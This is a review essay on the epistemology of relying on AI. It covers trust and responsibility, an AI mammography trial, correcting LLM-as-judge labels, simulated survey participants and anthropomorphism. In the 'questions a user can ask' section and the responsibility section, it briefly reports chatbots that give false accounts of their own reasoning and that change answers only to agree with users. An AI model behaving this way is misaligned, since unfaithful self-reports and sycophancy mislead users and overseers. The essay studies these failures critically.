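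### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this distinction to chatbots, arguing that a system designed to produce plausible text is indifferent to truth even when its statements are true. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. Their main claim is about "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, which is more difficult to attribute to a machine.

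One reply is that this describes base models better than current products. Developers now reward models for correct answers, and some products check claims by searching. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google's AI researchers, partly agree. They say a model may check that a reference exists, but does so to satisfy a demand such as a reward, and that present systems don't seek the truth for its own sake.

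Even if Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that chatbots are indifferent to truth, the answers may still be reliable. A fuel gauge can be reliable without caring about truth. An accountant who checks her figures only because her manager will check them again may not care about accuracy, but her figures may still be excellent. If the three are right, a chatbot's apparent sincerity is no reason to believe it, but a good record on similar questions still would be.

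### What trust requires

In Annette Baier's account, people who trust someone depend on that person's good will. A chatbot may have a kind persona, but researchers disagree about whether any aims lie behind it, so its manner is a poor guide to whether it has good will. On Baier's view, the user can rely on the chatbot but can't properly trust it.

C. Thi Nguyen describes another form of trust, an unquestioning attitude, which a climber can have towards a rope. A user can have the same attitude towards a chatbot. Koskinen (2023) points out in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that whether someone can feel trust in an object is a separate question from whether she is justified in relying on it. *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") accepts that people can trust AI in Nguyen's sense but says they should be ready to start questioning it when they notice signs of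 a fault. This is good advice about ropes, which usually fray before they break, but it helps less with a chatbot because its false answers can look just like its true ones.

Alvarado's *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* allows only epistemic trust in AI, which is trust in a system purely as a source of information. It rejects trust in medicines, or in doctors as carers, as a model for this kind of trust. Epistemic trust is the easiest kind for an AI system to earn, because it requires no good will and a system can earn it for some subjects but not others.

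### Who answers for an opaque system

Researchers constantly depend on work they can't check. A historian who uses a chemist's dating of a manuscript may not understand the method, and has to trust the chemist to be careful and honest. It is widely held that science can't do without such trust, a position Koskinen calls the necessary trust view. Training, peer review and records that other experts can examine limit the need for trust, but the people who do the checking have to be trustworthy too.

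Scientists can rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as someone else understands it. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that nobody has this understanding of a deep learning model, because even its developers can't follow how it reaches its results. On this view, scientists who use the model depend on something that can't be held responsible for its results, and no person can take full, informed responsibility for them.

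Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small printed patch that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. A classifier tends to label a photograph containing the patch as a toaster, whatever else it shows. A scientist would probably notice if a program called a seagull a toaster, but could miss an equally serious but less absurd mistake. Koskinen agrees that computational reliabilism describes how scientists use opaque programs, but objects that it replaces trust with reliance and leaves open who is responsible.

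Some philosophers suggest that a person and a device can form a single agent, for which the person takes responsibility. People rely on their own memories without knowing how memory works, so perhaps scientists could rely on an opaque program in the same way. Koskinen replies that science doesn't simply accept what people remember. Historians, for example, check recollections against other evidence, and scientists have to justify their claims in public.

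Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, argues that Koskinen asks too much. Peters thinks that taking responsibility for a system can reasonably require being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable, but not fully understanding how it works. Parents don't know everything that goes on in a three-year-old's brain, but they are commonly liable for the damage the child does. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required full understanding, nobody could answer for any scientific claim. Peters adds that Koskinen's standard might excuse the companies that build these systems from responsibility. Many AI models used in science are also simple enough to understand, and sometimes perform as well as opaque ones.

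People can be responsible for things they don't fully understand, as Peters says, but being responsible for a system's effects is different from vouching for what it produces. Parents who pay for a window their son broke aren't vouching for what he says. Similarly, a company may accept liability for its chatbot while warning users that it makes mistakes. The company's responsibility gives users a reason to believe an answer only if the company has tested answers of that kind or has enough to lose from errors that it will work to prevent them.

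Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if nobody is responsible for what a machine does, there is also a "testimony gap", which affects when its outputs can be reasons for belief. Köhler would deny that responsibility is missing, since makers and users can be to blame for what their instruments do. But a user could know whom to hold responsible for a false answer even though nobody had checked it before she read it.

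Marchal and colleagues propose ways to fill part of this gap. They want AI agents that produce and spread knowledge to demonstrate competence in each field, make claims that others can test, and behave as an honest and intellectually humble person would, regardless of their internal workings. An agent would have to show which evidence and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would fail. They also propose secure digital credentials that identify an agent's developer and model version, and logs of what agents tell one another. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine these logs.

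These measures would give other people more to check, though they wouldn't give Koskinen a person who understands the whole system. Scientists also rely on checks when they can't inspect another researcher's thinking. Much of this is still a proposal, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning that models write out today may be a plausible story about an answer they had already reached.

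### Questions a user can ask a speaker

A user can ask a chatbot what its answer means, how it knows and whether it is sure, which a driver can't do with a gauge. The chatbot will reply fluently to each question, but some of these replies are much more reliable than others.

Asking a chatbot what its answer means is often worthwhile. If it says Seville reaches 36 °C in July, a user can ask whether that is the average daily high or the record. The reply may show that she misunderstood the answer, although the figure could still be wrong.

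Asking the model how it knows helps if the reply leads to something she can check, such as an official record or a calculation. The model's description of how it reached its answer is much weaker evidence, as Claude's false account of its addition showed. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who treat chatbots' other answers as testimony need a principled reason to dismiss chatbots' statements about their inner states. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes looking for one by tracing where those statements come from. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the text that models first learned from, but common in the example dialogues that developers chose for later training. A model trained this way would probably deny being conscious whether or not it was, so the denial is little evidence either way.

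Asking a chatbot whether it is sure tests how it responds to pressure as well as what it knows. *AssertBench* (2025) presented models with facts that the user claimed were true or false, and found large differences in how well models kept to their judgement. The models it tested are now old, but Sturgeon and colleagues also found that training affects how firmly a model defends false beliefs. A chatbot may therefore change its answer only to agree with the user, or keep it only because it has learned to stand firm. It is more useful to ask what evidence would show the answer is wrong, because the user can then look for that evidence herself.

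The driver can also tell the chatbot it was wrong, and it will often apologise. When her brother apologises, she has some reason to expect that he will look at the gauge next time. But the chatbot's weights stay the same after the conversation, so unless the product stores the correction, the chatbot may repeat the mistake the next time she asks. Even a stored correction may not help anyone else.

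## Can it serve as a measuring instrument in research and medicine?

A radiologist who uses AI to read X-rays can treat its output as a reading and compare many readings with what later happens to the patients, so she doesn't have to ask the AI whether it is sure. Researchers now use AI systems in much the same way to identify objects in images, sort documents and predict how people would answer a survey. These uses differ greatly in how well anyone can check the readings.

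### When an instrument learns

Ecologists who want to know how much wood a forest contains can measure the trunks with a tape and use a published formula to convert girth into weight. A critic can then accept the measurements but dispute the formula. The ecologists can instead give aerial photographs to a neural network trained on forests of known weight, which returns a figure in tonnes. Training determined which features of a photograph matter and how they translate into weight, so there is no stated formula to dispute.

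Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that learned instruments like this take over inferences that scientists used to make openly, such as which data are relevant and which are noise. The choice of training photographs becomes part of the measuring procedure, though the ecologists may know little about it. Older instruments also depend on assumptions, such as the regular expansion of mercury, but their makers can state those assumptions and users can test them.

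This also changes what a statement of uncertainty means. Suppose the developers trained the network on pine forests and the ecologists use it on cork oaks. It reports 80 tonnes, plus or minus 5, where the 5 reflects its errors on pines. Averaging the results from a hundred photographs would reduce the random error, but not the error from treating oaks like pines. Žliobaitė calls this uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from incomplete knowledge of the measuring process and not from variation in the forest. A single confidence score may not reflect it. Uncertainty limits the precision of a tape measurement, but with the network it also affects whether the figure measures the oaks' weight at all.

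Replication also becomes harder to interpret. Two teams may use programs with the same name but different training data, so if their results disagree, the cause may be the software rather than the forests. Žliobaitė considers calibration and replication still necessary but no longer sufficient. How much more scientists need depends on how directly they can check the results. In breast screening, they can check them unusually well.

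### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden invites women for a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with AI-supported screening in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other and excluded 19 from the analysis. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

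| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, or about 82 women instead of 93. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded.

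The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and it held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but that with AI only 11 fewer cancers came to light between screenings. Some of the remaining 65 extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is therefore evidence that AI-supported screening finds more cancers, but weaker evidence that it spares women a late diagnosis.

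Doctors have good reasons to rely on this use of AI, even though they cannot follow how the software reaches its scores. The software always does the same task, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers it missed, whatever score it gave. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have differed only in how their mammograms were read. The researchers also compared this use of AI with what hospitals already did, so nobody had to decide how accurate an AI system should be in general.

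These reasons apply to the tested procedure, in which radiologists still read every mammogram. They don't show that a woman could rely on the software alone. The trial also used one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A hospital that installs a later version, or has different X-ray machines, needs some reason to think the result carries over. The model for diabetic eye disease, for example, behaved differently on a new type of camera.

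A good instrument can also give mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. With a specificity of 98.5%, about 790 women in the AI group had a false alarm, compared with 338 whose cancer was found. Using the number of alarms to estimate the number of cancers would give a figure that is far too high. Researchers face the same problem when they use a language model to count things.

### Language models that label and grade

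Suppose a hospital has 10,000 letters from patients and wants to know what share of them complain about delays. A language model flags 14%. When staff checked the model on earlier letters, it flagged 90% of those that complained about delays (a sensitivity of 0.90) and left 95% of the others unflagged (a specificity of 0.95).

The flagged letters include some real complaints and some false alarms. If the true share is θ, then

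0.14 = 0.90 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ).

Solving this for θ gives a general correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.85, or about 10.6%. Nearly a third of the flagged letters are false alarms. This correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when developers use one language model to grade the answers of another.

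The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Suppose the new letters often mention waiting without complaining about it, and the model's specificity falls to 0.90. The true share is then (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. The model still flags 14% of the letters, so that figure alone would not reveal that the share of complaints is now less than half what it was.

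Correcting results for poorly known error rates can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether items that other models recommended were in a catalogue. People had labelled only three items that were missing from the film catalogue MovieLens, so the estimate of the model's specificity rested on those three. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labellers could also see the model's verdicts, which may have nudged them towards agreeing and made the model look more accurate than it was.

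That judge also made 16 errors in one direction and 8 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only four percentage points. A model can estimate a share fairly well even if many of its individual labels are wrong. The hospital might safely publish the share of complaints about delays, but it should not rely on the model's labels alone to decide which patients get an apology.

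### How a small human sample protects the estimate

The hospital doesn't have to assume that the old error rates still apply. A member of staff can read 500 of the new letters, drawn at random, while the model labels all 10,000. Statisticians call the method that combines the two prediction-powered inference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives one version of it:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the rest − model's share in the sample).

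Suppose the reader finds complaints in 5.4% of the 500 letters, while the model flags 14.6% of the same letters and 14.0% of the rest. The model flags far too many letters in both groups, so most of the excess cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference suggests that the random sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of complaints than the other letters. Statisticians choose λ, the weight given to this difference, to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a model with these error rates, λ would be about 0.3, so the estimate is 5.4 + 0.3 × (14.0 − 14.6), or about 5.2%.

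If the model's labels were worthless, the best λ would be close to zero and the hospital would be left with the reader's 5.4%. A bad model therefore wastes some computing time but does not bias the estimate, as long as the reader labels correctly and the letters are a random sample.

The gain in precision can be modest. If *r* is the correlation between the model's labels and the reader's, and the model labels a very large number of letters, then *n* letters read by a person, combined with the model's labels, give about the same precision as *n* / (1 − *r*²) letters read by a person alone. In this example *r* is about 0.5, so the 500 letters give the precision of about 660, which saves someone at the hospital from reading another 160.

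One advantage of the older correction is that the hospital can reuse its error rates on later batches without reading more letters, but this is safe only if the rates stay the same.

### Simulated participants in experiments

Social scientists have also begun to use language models in place of human participants. A researcher describes a person to the model by traits such as age, sex and education, gives it the material from an experiment, and asks how that person would respond. Researchers call a collection of such answers a silicon sample. The method could work because models learn to continue text as many different speakers would.

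The strongest evidence in favour comes from a study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, the researchers gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants and compared its predictions with the real results. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The correlation was 0.90 for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling results it had seen.

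The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and a correlation does not measure that kind of error. If three messages really raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 8 points correlate perfectly with the real effects. Someone who only wants to pick the best message could still use these predictions. But the number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study around the doubled figures would recruit only a quarter of the people required.

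Models do worse when researchers ask whether there is any effect at all. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Cui, Li and Zhou repeated psychology and management experiments with simulated participants. The latest version covers 156 experiments and three models, which reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects but only 46 to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. In *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), Hullman, Broska and colleagues point out that when the original study had found no significant effect, the simulated participants produced one up to 83% of the time.

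If one model had both of the highest rates, it would produce a significant effect about as often when the human study had found none as when it had found one, so a significant result from it would be almost no evidence of an effect. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* reports that simulated participants differ too little from one another, which may be part of the reason models produce significant effects where human studies found none. A significance test compares the difference between two groups with the spread of answers within them. If the spread is half what it should be, the same difference counts as twice as large in the test.

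More recent experiments also support relying on models more for the direction of an effect than for its size. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, turned each participant in a survey experiment about judging accuracy into a prompt and asked several models for the same rating from 0 to 10. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects and the patterns of who was most affected varied from model to model. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) simulated both individuals and groups deliberating together. The simulations matched the human results in all three individual experiments and the direction of the effect in five of six group comparisons. That is promising, though random guessing would match at least five of six directions about 11% of the time.

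### Simulated opinion polls

A pollster needs to know what share of people hold each view, which is harder to predict than which of two messages works better. Some researchers try to improve the simulation by giving the model a real person's earlier answers or a long interview with them. They call the result a digital twin. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues, who built twins of about 1,000 people from interviews. On a major American social survey, the twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later.

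The twins could reach that figure while capturing little of what makes people different, if most people give the same answers. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question and each person repeats her own answer 90% of the time. A program that always answers yes matches 80% of the answers and scores 80/90, or 89%, without any information about anyone. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that a newer study found twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on.

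The Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion about whole populations. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that surveys of digital twins gave poor estimates of public opinion, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith adds that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A company that used them to check for objections to a new product might therefore miss objections that real customers have.

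Ashokkumar's team also found differences between groups, but in their experiments GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. The studies used different methods and gave the models different tasks, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that a fixed adjustment for each group would not correct simulated polls.

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, has published several critical tests. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that in the company's first test, simulated samples came within four percentage points of human ones on common political questions. The average error within subgroups was 10 points, and it reached 30 points for the smallest. Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out in the total, as they did for the model that judged catalogue items.

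AI systems also simulate answers to familiar questions more accurately than answers to new ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, another Verasight report, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system called THESEUS. Its results were 2.1 points off a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question that pollsters ask constantly, but up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With a random sample of real people, the same increase would cut the margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4. Simulating more people makes the average of the model's answers more precise but doesn't reduce its bias.

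Simulated samples can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research blog, describes how Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They compared 21 datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini with three samples of real people. The simulated surveys became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing the human ones.

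The results also depend on how researchers set up the simulation. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 252 defensible combinations of settings and found that how closely the results matched human data varied substantially. A researcher could therefore try several settings and report the one that gave the answer she hoped for, perhaps without realising it.

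Election results can test simulated polls without relying on another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared predictions for 14 races with the votes. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by an average of 8.3 points, and averages of ordinary polls missed it by 6.4, with large misses given more weight in both figures. Ordinary polls did better in these races, but the difference is too small for 14 races to show that they are more accurate in general.

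### Conditions for a sound measurement

Ben Recht asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. He points out in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026) that forecasters can predict an election without talking to voters. The ballot count will show how good the prediction was. The share of people who would vote for a candidate today is a vaguer quantity, and a pollster can check a simulation of it only by asking people.

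An AI measurement is therefore soundest when people can find the right answer without the AI. Later diagnoses provide that check in breast screening, and a person who reads the letters provides it for the hospital. The checked cases also have to resemble the ones that matter. THESEUS's good result on presidential approval, for instance, is little evidence of accuracy on a question that pollsters have never asked. The system also has to stay the same between the check and its use.

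A model's accuracy also depends on what is being measured. Models have done better at estimating averages and rankings than at estimating the spread of opinion or the responses of small groups and particular individuals. A health agency with ten possible vaccination messages could reasonably use a model to choose the three most promising and then test those on real people. If the model ranks the messages badly, the agency may miss a good one, but the test will still show how well the chosen three work. Ashokkumar's team found that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts gave more accurate results than either alone.

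Hullman and colleagues consider simulation useful for exploratory work of this kind. They object when researchers show that a model matches people in one study and then treat its answers as human data in another, because a match in the first study can't rule out systematic errors in the second. To confirm a result, they prefer to combine simulated answers with a human sample, much as the hospital did with its letters. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, worked out when this makes experiments more precise and published software for dividing a budget between people and predictions. If the predictions correlate with people's answers at only 0.2, though, using them with 1,000 participants gives about the same precision as 1,040 participants without them, so the researcher might do as well to recruit another 40 people.

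Some researchers hope to use simulation to study groups for which human data are scarcest, such as small minorities, political elites or people in the past. Verasight found the largest errors in small groups. A researcher can still look for members of a minority to survey, but nobody can collect the human sample needed to correct a simulation of people who lived in 1890.

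## Does what people take AI to be change how far they rely on it?

People who think of a chatbot as a search engine may expect a published source behind every answer, while people who think of it as a friend may expect it to care about their interests. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that the more human a chatbot seems, the more people tend to trust its responses. It refers to itself as "I", takes follow-up questions and pauses before replying, as if it were thinking. Surveys confirm that many people think of AI in human terms, but experiments give much weaker support to the idea that this makes them rely on it more.

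### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. If a user rejects 4 of the 80 right ones, her under-reliance is 5%. If she also accepts 15 of the 20 wrong ones, her over-reliance is 75%.

Altogether she made the correct decision 81 times out of 100, only one more than if she had accepted every recommendation unread. Being more suspicious of every recommendation would not necessarily help her. If she caught another 5 wrong recommendations but also rejected another 10 right ones, her over-reliance would fall to 50%, but her under-reliance would rise to 17.5% and only 76 of her decisions would be correct. That might still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation could do serious harm.

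Counting mistakes can mislead unless we also know how often the AI's advice was right and how often it was wrong. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, and in 13 they followed advice that was both incorrect and irrelevant. The study concludes that the students did not over-rely on AI. But if ChatGPT was right much more often than it was wrong, they had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. In another 46 conversations, students answered wrongly after following advice that was correct but irrelevant to the question, which also looks like over-reliance.

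### What the public compares AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about a thousand people a month in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but everyone in it came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

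The researchers grouped 11,790 usable answers, first with software and then by hand, and identified 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). They also scored each answer for warmth, competence and human-likeness. For human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher".

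Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. They attributed 34% more human-likeness and 41% more warmth to AI, but 8% less competence.

Participants also answered questions about how far they trusted AI and whether they intended to use it. Demographic differences, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%, and raised the figure for willingness to adopt AI from 10% to 18%. People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Human-like metaphors therefore don't always go with trust, since a thief is human too. One participant compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time, because he has a lot to say but doesn't understand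 the context.

These are correlations, and Cheng and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from them. Someone may trust a chatbot because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because it has often helped them. The researchers also questioned different people each month, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind. No one in the study accepted or rejected an answer, so it measured how much people said they trusted AI, not how far they relied on it. The researchers suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate way to think of AI than "genie" or "god", but their data can't show whether people who started thinking of it that way would make fewer mistakes.

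### Describing the same system in different words

Researchers can test whether descriptions have an effect by randomly assigning people to read different accounts of the same system. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) did this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, with 954 people and 16 invented products, such as a tutoring app and a drone. ("Probabilistic automation" is their preferred name for AI, a term they consider poorly defined.) They wrote two short descriptions of each product, one with human-like language, such as "know", "decide" or a mention of neurons, and one without it. Participants saw pairs of similar products, one described in each way, and chose the one they would trust more.

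When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the human-like description over the one with the plain description 51% of the time (2,544 to 2,441), which is close enough to half to be chance. The result was almost the same when they judged which product would give better output for its users.

The exceptions were personal assistants, where people preferred the human-like descriptions in both studies, and drones, where they preferred the plain descriptions in one. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, though the repeated result for personal assistants is harder to dismiss. Participants' comments suggest that they cared more about what could go wrong. For example, one said they would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people.

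In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had participants read much longer texts, seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version included the remark that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, such as who is to blame for the harm it causes and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They found evidence that the wording made little difference, which is more informative than failing to detect a difference.

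They found such evidence for 12 of their 13 measures when they combined the two technologies, and the thirteenth was inconclusive. But another 97 participants, who read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, afterwards took a less favourable view of its effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. A text's claims about AI seem to have mattered more than whether it used human terms.

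Neither experiment tested reliance on real answers, since the first used fictional products and the second asked for general opinions. Hou and colleagues also note that people encounter such language every day for years, which might affect them in ways that one reading session does not. But the claim that calling AI "intelligent" makes the public rely on it too much needs evidence, and these experiments don't provide it.

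### Human-like design and beliefs about minds

How a system presents itself may matter more than what others write about it. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people trusted self-driving cars more if the cars had a name, a gender and a voice, though none of these affects how well a car drives. It also cites research in which human-like features changed the trust people reported more than the trust they showed in their behaviour, which depended more on the accuracy of the advice.

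Recent experiments show that designers can easily make a system seem more human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight versions of an AI adviser, varying whether its photo, name and writing style were human or machine-like. Writing style had the largest effect on how human it seemed. People rated an adviser with a human photo and name as clearly less human-like when it wrote like a machine than when it wrote like a person. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested more and less human-like chatbots on 2,400 people in several countries. The more human-like design raised ratings of human-likeness, but its effects on engagement and trust diverged, so a company can't assume that customers everywhere will trust a more human-like chatbot more.

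The study by Inie and colleagues, which Lin cites, is poor support for Lin's claim that human-like interface cues change people's judgements of accuracy and risk. The study varied descriptions instead of interfaces and found no overall effect.

In their own experiment, Colombatto and colleagues measured people's behavior as well as what they reported. They asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer supposedly from ChatGPT, and let them change their own. The supposed ChatGPT answers actually came from earlier participants, so the researchers could control how accurate they were. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, for ten mental states connected with intelligence, such as reasoning, and for ten connected with experience, such as fear.

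People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who attributed a greater capacity for experience to it did so slightly less often. There was strong evidence that people who thought it more conscious were not more likely to follow its advice. They did report more general trust in it, so a questionnaire alone would have given the wrong impression of their behavior.

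Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing ChatGPT's advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. Since each question had only two possible answers, these figures imply that the advice was right in only about half of the cases where it disagreed with the participant. Participants switched in 58% of disagreements, but their accuracy rose only to 63.1%, so they must have switched to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones. Someone who switched more often because she thought ChatGPT was intelligent would have relied on it more without, on average, becoming more accurate.

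The researchers did not change anyone's beliefs, so this link may not be causal either. People who doubt their own knowledge of geography might both think ChatGPT more intelligent and change more of their answers. The advice was also about facts. Believing that a chatbot has feelings might matter more to someone asking it about her marriage.

### Mistaking generation for search

Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports a Pew survey that found 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, mainly to search for information. Many people also think chatbots work by searching. In a poll reported in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% of respondents thought that AI looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the answer the pollsters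 counted as correct, that AI guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%, so regular use does not seem to teach people how AI works.

The poll's correct answer describes the model better than it describes many current products, which may search the web before they reply. Someone who has watched a chatbot list the pages it found has some reason to say that it looks things up, but would be wrong to assume that it always does so or that it copies its answer from those pages.

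Anyone who assumes that a chatbot looks up its answers could misread it in several ways. If it gives 1874 as the founding year of a little-known school, the exact date looks as if it came from a record, though the model may have guessed it. If it replies that it has no information about the school, the user may conclude that no record exists. Two different answers to the same question may look like a disagreement between sources. In March 2023, one of Heersmink's group asked Google and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google gave 1503, which the group counts as correct, and ChatGPT gave 1802. A reader who thought ChatGPT had looked up the date might have wondered which archive it came from, though there may have been none.

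Conversely, a user convinced that chatbots only ever guess may ignore an accurate figure from an official table, even with a link to the table beside it. These errors follow from the beliefs, but the poll did not observe anyone using a chatbot, so we can't tell from it how often people make them.

### The same confusion in publishers' policies

Institutions that write rules for AI can make similar mistakes. Lin examined the AI policies of academic publishers and psychology associations as they stood in April 2026. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that some language models learn only from content published before a certain date "and therefore present an incomplete picture". Lin objects that this blurs the distinction between a trained model and the deployed system. A model's training may have ended last year, but a product that searches can still find an article from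 last week. The better question is whether a given system relies only on its weights or also retrieves current material, and in either case how someone verified the important claims.

An editor who took the warning literally might distrust a good summary of this month's papers because the model's training ended earlier. She might also accept a claim about a 2015 paper because the paper predates the cut-off, although the model may describe it inaccurately.

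Another policy, from the American Psychological Association, warns that the organisation running a generative AI system will probably have access to whatever people enter. Lin would rather ask where a product stores the material, who can see it, and whether the company may use it for training. Those questions are more precise, but a reviewer with a confidential manuscript often can't find out the answers. The warning describes the technology loosely, but it is still sound advice because it would lead her to keep the manuscript out of the system.

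It is less clear whether such policies affect behaviour at all. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70% of journals had adopted an AI policy, usually requiring authors to disclose AI use. AI-assisted writing kept increasing, and journals with a policy had about as much of it as journals without one. The journals chose whether to adopt a policy, so this comparison shows only a correlation. It also doesn't test whether a more accurate policy would work better.

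### Whether teaching people helps

If false beliefs about AI cause misplaced reliance, teaching people how AI works should reduce that reliance. There is some evidence that teaching can change behaviour as well as attitudes. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends teaching habits such as questioning an answer, along with facts about how AI works, because pupils who can judge an explanation elsewhere may not do so when a model gives them a fluent one. It also recommends measuring what pupils do as well as what they report. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that explaining next-token prediction would have been enough, or that the new habits will last.

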